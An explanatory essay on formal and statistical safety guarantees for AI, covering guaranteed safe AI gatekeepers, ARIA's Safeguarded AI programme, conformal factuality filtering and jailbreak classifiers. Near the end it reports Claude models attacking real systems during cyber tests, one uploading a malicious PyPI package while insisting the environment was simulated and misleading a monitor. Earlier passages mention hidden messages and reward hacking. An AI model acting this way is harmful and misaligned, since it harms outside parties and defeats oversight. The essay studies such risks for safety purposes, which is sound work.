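The lender's model makes one narrow kind of decision. Some researchers want formal guarantees for much more capable AI systems, which can write software or operate machines with little supervision. Their work is part of alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Most alignment techniques in use have no formal guarantees. The record of fairness toolkits, differential privacy, verifiers and conformal prediction is useful evidence of what could happen to an alignment technique that did, although powerful AI differs from those cases in several ways.

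### A gatekeeper for an AI that nobody can analyze

The most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also recognize a test and behave well only while the test lasts. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

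Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an AI controls the spillway gates at a hydroelectric dam. Opening the gates lets water escape without generating electricity, so the AI tends to keep them closed.

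1. The world model gives ranges instead of forecasts. Rain and rivers raise the water by 0 to 3 meters an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 4 meters an hour.
2. The safety specification requires that the water never rise above 50 meters. A more realistic one might cap the yearly probability of a flood at one in a million.
3. Every hour, the AI proposes a setting for the gates.
4. The verifier calculates the highest level that the world model allows. If the water is at 46 meters, closed gates could bring it to 49, so the verifier approves. If it is at 48, closed gates could bring it to 51, so the verifier refuses.
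5. After a refusal, a simple backup controller opens the gates fully. The water then falls by at least 1 meter an hour, even in the heaviest rain that the model allows.

If the water starts below 50 meters, it stays there as long as the world model is right. The system carries out the AI's chosen action only when the next level is safe, and the backup can lower the water from any safe level, so the verifier has to check only an hour ahead.

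It also doesn't require inspecting the AI's internals. The proof would still hold if the network were far too large for any neural network verifier, or if it were trying to flood the valley. Steve Omohundro, another coauthor of the paper, calls such a checkpoint a gatekeeper. An AI that can choose among many acceptable answers might still hide a message in its choice. To prevent this, Ammann suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

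The dam is an easy case because a single number describes the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a rule that an AI should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. They acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest combining several specifications or learning a range of them.

### What the critics doubt

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof did not rule out a defective transistor, let alone guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure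 rate only from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies that a world model has to be sound but not exact. A model is sound if the truth always lies within the range it gives. For example, engineers at a dam need to set a limit that the rain will not exceed, but they don't have to predict the rain.

But that limit must hold in the worst hour, perhaps when another dam upstream breaks. If the designers widened the range to 10 meters an hour, the gates could not keep up and the verifier could not prove the dam safe. Keeping it at 3 would let the proof succeed, but the proof might rest on a false assumption. Loose bounds cause the same difficulty for neural network verifiers, but a verifier can calculate a correct bound from the network itself, while the dam's designers have to rely on weather records and judgment.

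Ammann's further safeguard is a runtime monitor, a program that compares events with the world model and switches to the backup when they don't match. If the water rose 3.4 meters in an hour with the gates closed, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong, but switching to the backup would help only if the gates could still handle the water. A critic who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted responded to Ammann that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is sensible even with a guarantee, because every guarantee has assumptions that should be checked. Still, the name overstates what the method can deliver. One researcher who works on the approach described it as adding some layers of protection among many, and conceded that "guaranteed" is then a misnomer.

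The dispute over synthetic DNA shows that the difficulty of a safety proof depends on the specification chosen. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann would instead check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and she says it is too hard for current technology.

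Omohundro proposes a still simpler design, a synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A proof about this machine seems achievable, because the program only compares a request with the list. But the board must still judge which sequences are safe, and a researcher with a new sequence has to wait for the board's decision.

Some of the disagreement is about how strong the promised guarantees are. Dickson writes that proponents expect failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British program in this field, points out that the specification may allow a small probability of harm. Dickson also complains that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. This complaint is harder to answer, and a 2026 plan for the British program lists it as a problem that still needs work.

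Ammann also concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and that it doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She considers it a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains. Formal methods again seem to work best where engineers already understand the system well, which excludes much of what people use language models for.

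World models that learn from data might widen the range. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that, as they learn, build a model they can analyze formally, and it cites work on measuring how far such a model differs from its environment. But Yu (2026), who reviewed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe. A model of the dam that was right in 99.9 percent of hours would still be wrong for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could come during the floods.

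### How the British program changed course

The largest test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The proposal's lead author, David Dalrymple, was the program's first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

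ARIA dropped much of this plan within two years. It had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning the program needed, but canceled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would therefore probably appear without ARIA's help. ARIA also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems.

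*Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million into software tools that let AI agents write and check formal proofs. In the plan, Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now applies its tools mainly to cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027.

By late 2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had produced more projects than finished systems. The agency is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a verified system and up to £3 million to a team that would attack those systems. The team on an earlier project interviewed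 more than 80 people working in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now developing tools with industrial partners. ARIA has not announced an AI that runs a grid or a factory under the full three-part guarantee.

ARIA's program moved from physical systems, where somebody has to build a world model, to software, where the specification is easier to write. It also gave up on a goal that required other organizations to agree. One would expect both changes if specifications and incentives were the main obstacles. However, ARIA doesn't present the change as a failure of the approach, and it is sensible for an agency to stop funding something the market will supply.

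Verified software would make attacks by an AI much harder, but it wouldn't make the AI do what its operators intend. For this reason, the critic from the workshop said that better software security isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it would help contain untrusted AI systems and prevent the theft of powerful models, which seems right.

### Statistical guarantees for written answers

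Language models are too open-ended for a gatekeeper, but weaker, statistical guarantees can cover some of their answers. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to text. Their program splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score too low.

To set the cutoff, people check every claim in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, the program records the highest score it gave a false claim, since deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims. It then picks the cutoff from these scores as the clinic's program picked its threshold. If a target of 90 percent gives a cutoff of 0.7, and a new answer has five claims that score 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.40, the program deletes the last two.

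The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90 percent of filtered answers contain no false claim, provided that new questions resemble the old ones. An answer whose claims have all been removed counts as correct, so the guarantee is useful only if the filter keeps enough of each answer. On biographies, general knowledge questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of answers were correct while keeping most of the original text.

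Deleting individual claims can ruin an argument, because later steps may depend on them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a step only if the steps that support it also remain. On mathematics problems, the method reached 90 percent correctness by this stricter standard and kept at least 80 percent of the claims. Losing up to a fifth of the claims to get the guarantee may be tolerable in a summary, but not in a proof that needs every step.

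Better confidence scores reduce the loss of good claims. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that look up documents before answering. Its method uses information from the lookup and kept up to 60 percent more good claims than the plain method, with the same guarantee.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average size of an error instead of how often one occurs. The loss might be the number of false claims that survive, as a share of the claims in the original answer. Let λ be the strictness of the filter and R̂(λ) the average loss on n calibration answers. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the filter gets stricter. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

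(n · R̂(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new answer is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the new answer being as bad as possible. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 5 percent, the average calibration loss can be at most 4/99, or about 4 percent.

A developer could use the same rule to decide how strictly to block dangerous requests. But people who want to misuse a model look for requests unlike any in the calibration data, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. A guarantee about individual claims also doesn't prevent an answer from misleading people. Dickson notes that real photos and true statements can deceive out of context. A filter that deletes part of an answer can remove the context that the remaining claims need.

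### What companies adopted instead

The best-known alignment method in wide use is training on human feedback. People compare several answers from a model, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and further training pushes the original model toward answers that score highly. This process does not prove that the finished model will behave well on a new request. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a capable enough system could get high scores by taking control of the scoring instead of doing what people want.

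Companies adopted the method anyway, because it made the product visibly better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the full-size model, the extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for the original training. That figure leaves out the work of the people who wrote and ranked answers. The method also lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, though mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss.

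Automatic classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, met a more immediate need. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that needs much less compute. The table gives the published overheads.

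| Method | Benefit | Added computing | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback (2022) | People preferred the answers to those of a model over 100 times larger. | Less than 2 percent of the original training | Lower scores on some tests |
| Classifiers (2025) | The success rate of test jailbreaks fell from 86 to 4.4 percent. | 23.7 percent for every use | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
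| Classifiers (2026) | Strong protection continued at a much lower cost. | One-fortieth of a simpler design | 0.05 percent of requests refused |

If nearly all of those refusals are mistakes, the 2025 classifiers wrongly refused up to 3,800 requests per million and the 2026 version up to 500. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the first is an increase in all refusals and the second is the classifiers' own rate.

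An extra 23.7 percent of computing is far more than conformal prediction needs, so companies do accept substantial overhead for protection without a formal guarantee. Anthropic had committed to stronger precautions for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and it could measure within weeks whether jailbreaks still worked. It could also reduce the overhead step by step, because no proof restricted how it redesigned the system.

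### The tests that reached the real internet

Any safety argument can fail when one of its assumptions is false, as an incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The task in each test was to find secret information on a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In July, Anthropic had blamed a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

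Even a correct formal proof might not have prevented the intrusions into real companies' systems. If the world model had contained only the fictional network, a verifier could have produced a sound proof that no action would harm an outsider.

The models had evidence that the assumption was false, but they didn't use it reliably. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mentioned possible harm more readily but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Another model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

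Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but Anthropic had switched such safeguards off for the tests, as is usual when measuring what a model can do. A runtime monitor for a gatekeeper should therefore observe the environment directly and not depend on the AI's account of it.

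Anthropic's ordinary testing before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, so it did no better than a proof would have. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Training therefore seems to have reduced the problem without removing it.

A program inside the test environment could easily have checked the failed assumption by trying to reach a public website before each run. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Finding the incidents afterward took much more work. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident, and a second search covered about 481 million.

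### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

Guaranteed safe AI faces the same three obstacles. At the dam, the verifier does not allow the gates to stay closed when the water is above 47 meters, even on a dry day, so the operator wastes water it could have used. If the rain were harder to predict, the safety margin would have to be larger and more water would be wasted. The specification is simple for a dam, very hard for DNA and, by Ammann's own account, out of reach for a chatbot. The developer would also have to pay for the gatekeeper, although much of the benefit would go to others.

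Advanced AI differs in that a few laboratories decide how the strongest models work. Such concentration has helped guarantees spread before. Google's decision to require differential privacy for new Gboard language models trained on user data covered a great many people, and chip verification spread through a few large companies. But the AI laboratories compete, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that building formally verified software in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A rule inside a few laboratories also wouldn't bind people who download a powerful model and run it themselves. ARIA, which had hoped that the riskiest models might not become openly available, gave this as a reason for changing course.

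The stakes are also larger. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems at least as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict. Larger stakes justify more spending by society, but they don't necessarily change what a company will spend. Intel paid for its faulty chips, whereas a company that caused a catastrophe could lose no more than it is worth. High stakes would therefore help mainly by giving governments a reason to demand evidence, and governments might accept evidence other than a proof. Dickson notes that no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash, although such a proof would be very valuable.

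The most important difference is that AI can now write proofs. Dickson granted in 2024 that AI would help with proving, but expected modeling and specification to stay hard until superintelligence arrived. The first prediction has clearly come true, and the second is still open. Ammann's plan would use AI to draft specifications and look for surprising cases they allow.

But a proof checker can't check whether a specification is right. If AI systems write the specifications too, people need some reason to trust what those systems write, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. Ammann says it is an open question for the program how reliable these systems are. Her plan therefore also funds tools that help people review specifications, and how well those tools work may matter more than how quickly proofs can be produced.

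### Questions to ask about a proposed technique

The record suggests some practical questions for anyone assessing an alignment technique that promises a guarantee.

1. If the theorem held and a disaster still happened, what would the disaster look like? If the answer is the very harm that people fear, the specification is wrong.
2. Who checks the assumptions while the system runs, and can they do so without relying on the AI's own statements?
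3. How much useful work does the technique prevent? A gatekeeper that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so a report should give the share of good actions it refuses, just as a report on filtering should give the share of text it deletes.
4. Does the technique beat the best method without a theorem at the same cost? Conformal filtering, for example, should compete with simply asking a model to leave out claims it is unsure of.
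5. Does the guarantee still hold when somebody is trying to break it?
6. Would the organization that has to pay for the technique gain from it, and if not, who could make it pay?
7. What demonstration, by what date, would show that the technique works outside a laboratory?

Dalrymple suggests a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration, and it does well on most of these questions. Its designers can state which messages it must block, and attackers can try to get others through. The operator both pays for the firewall and benefits from it. It does less well on the first question, because its theorem would still hold if an AI already inside the control room shut down the grid.
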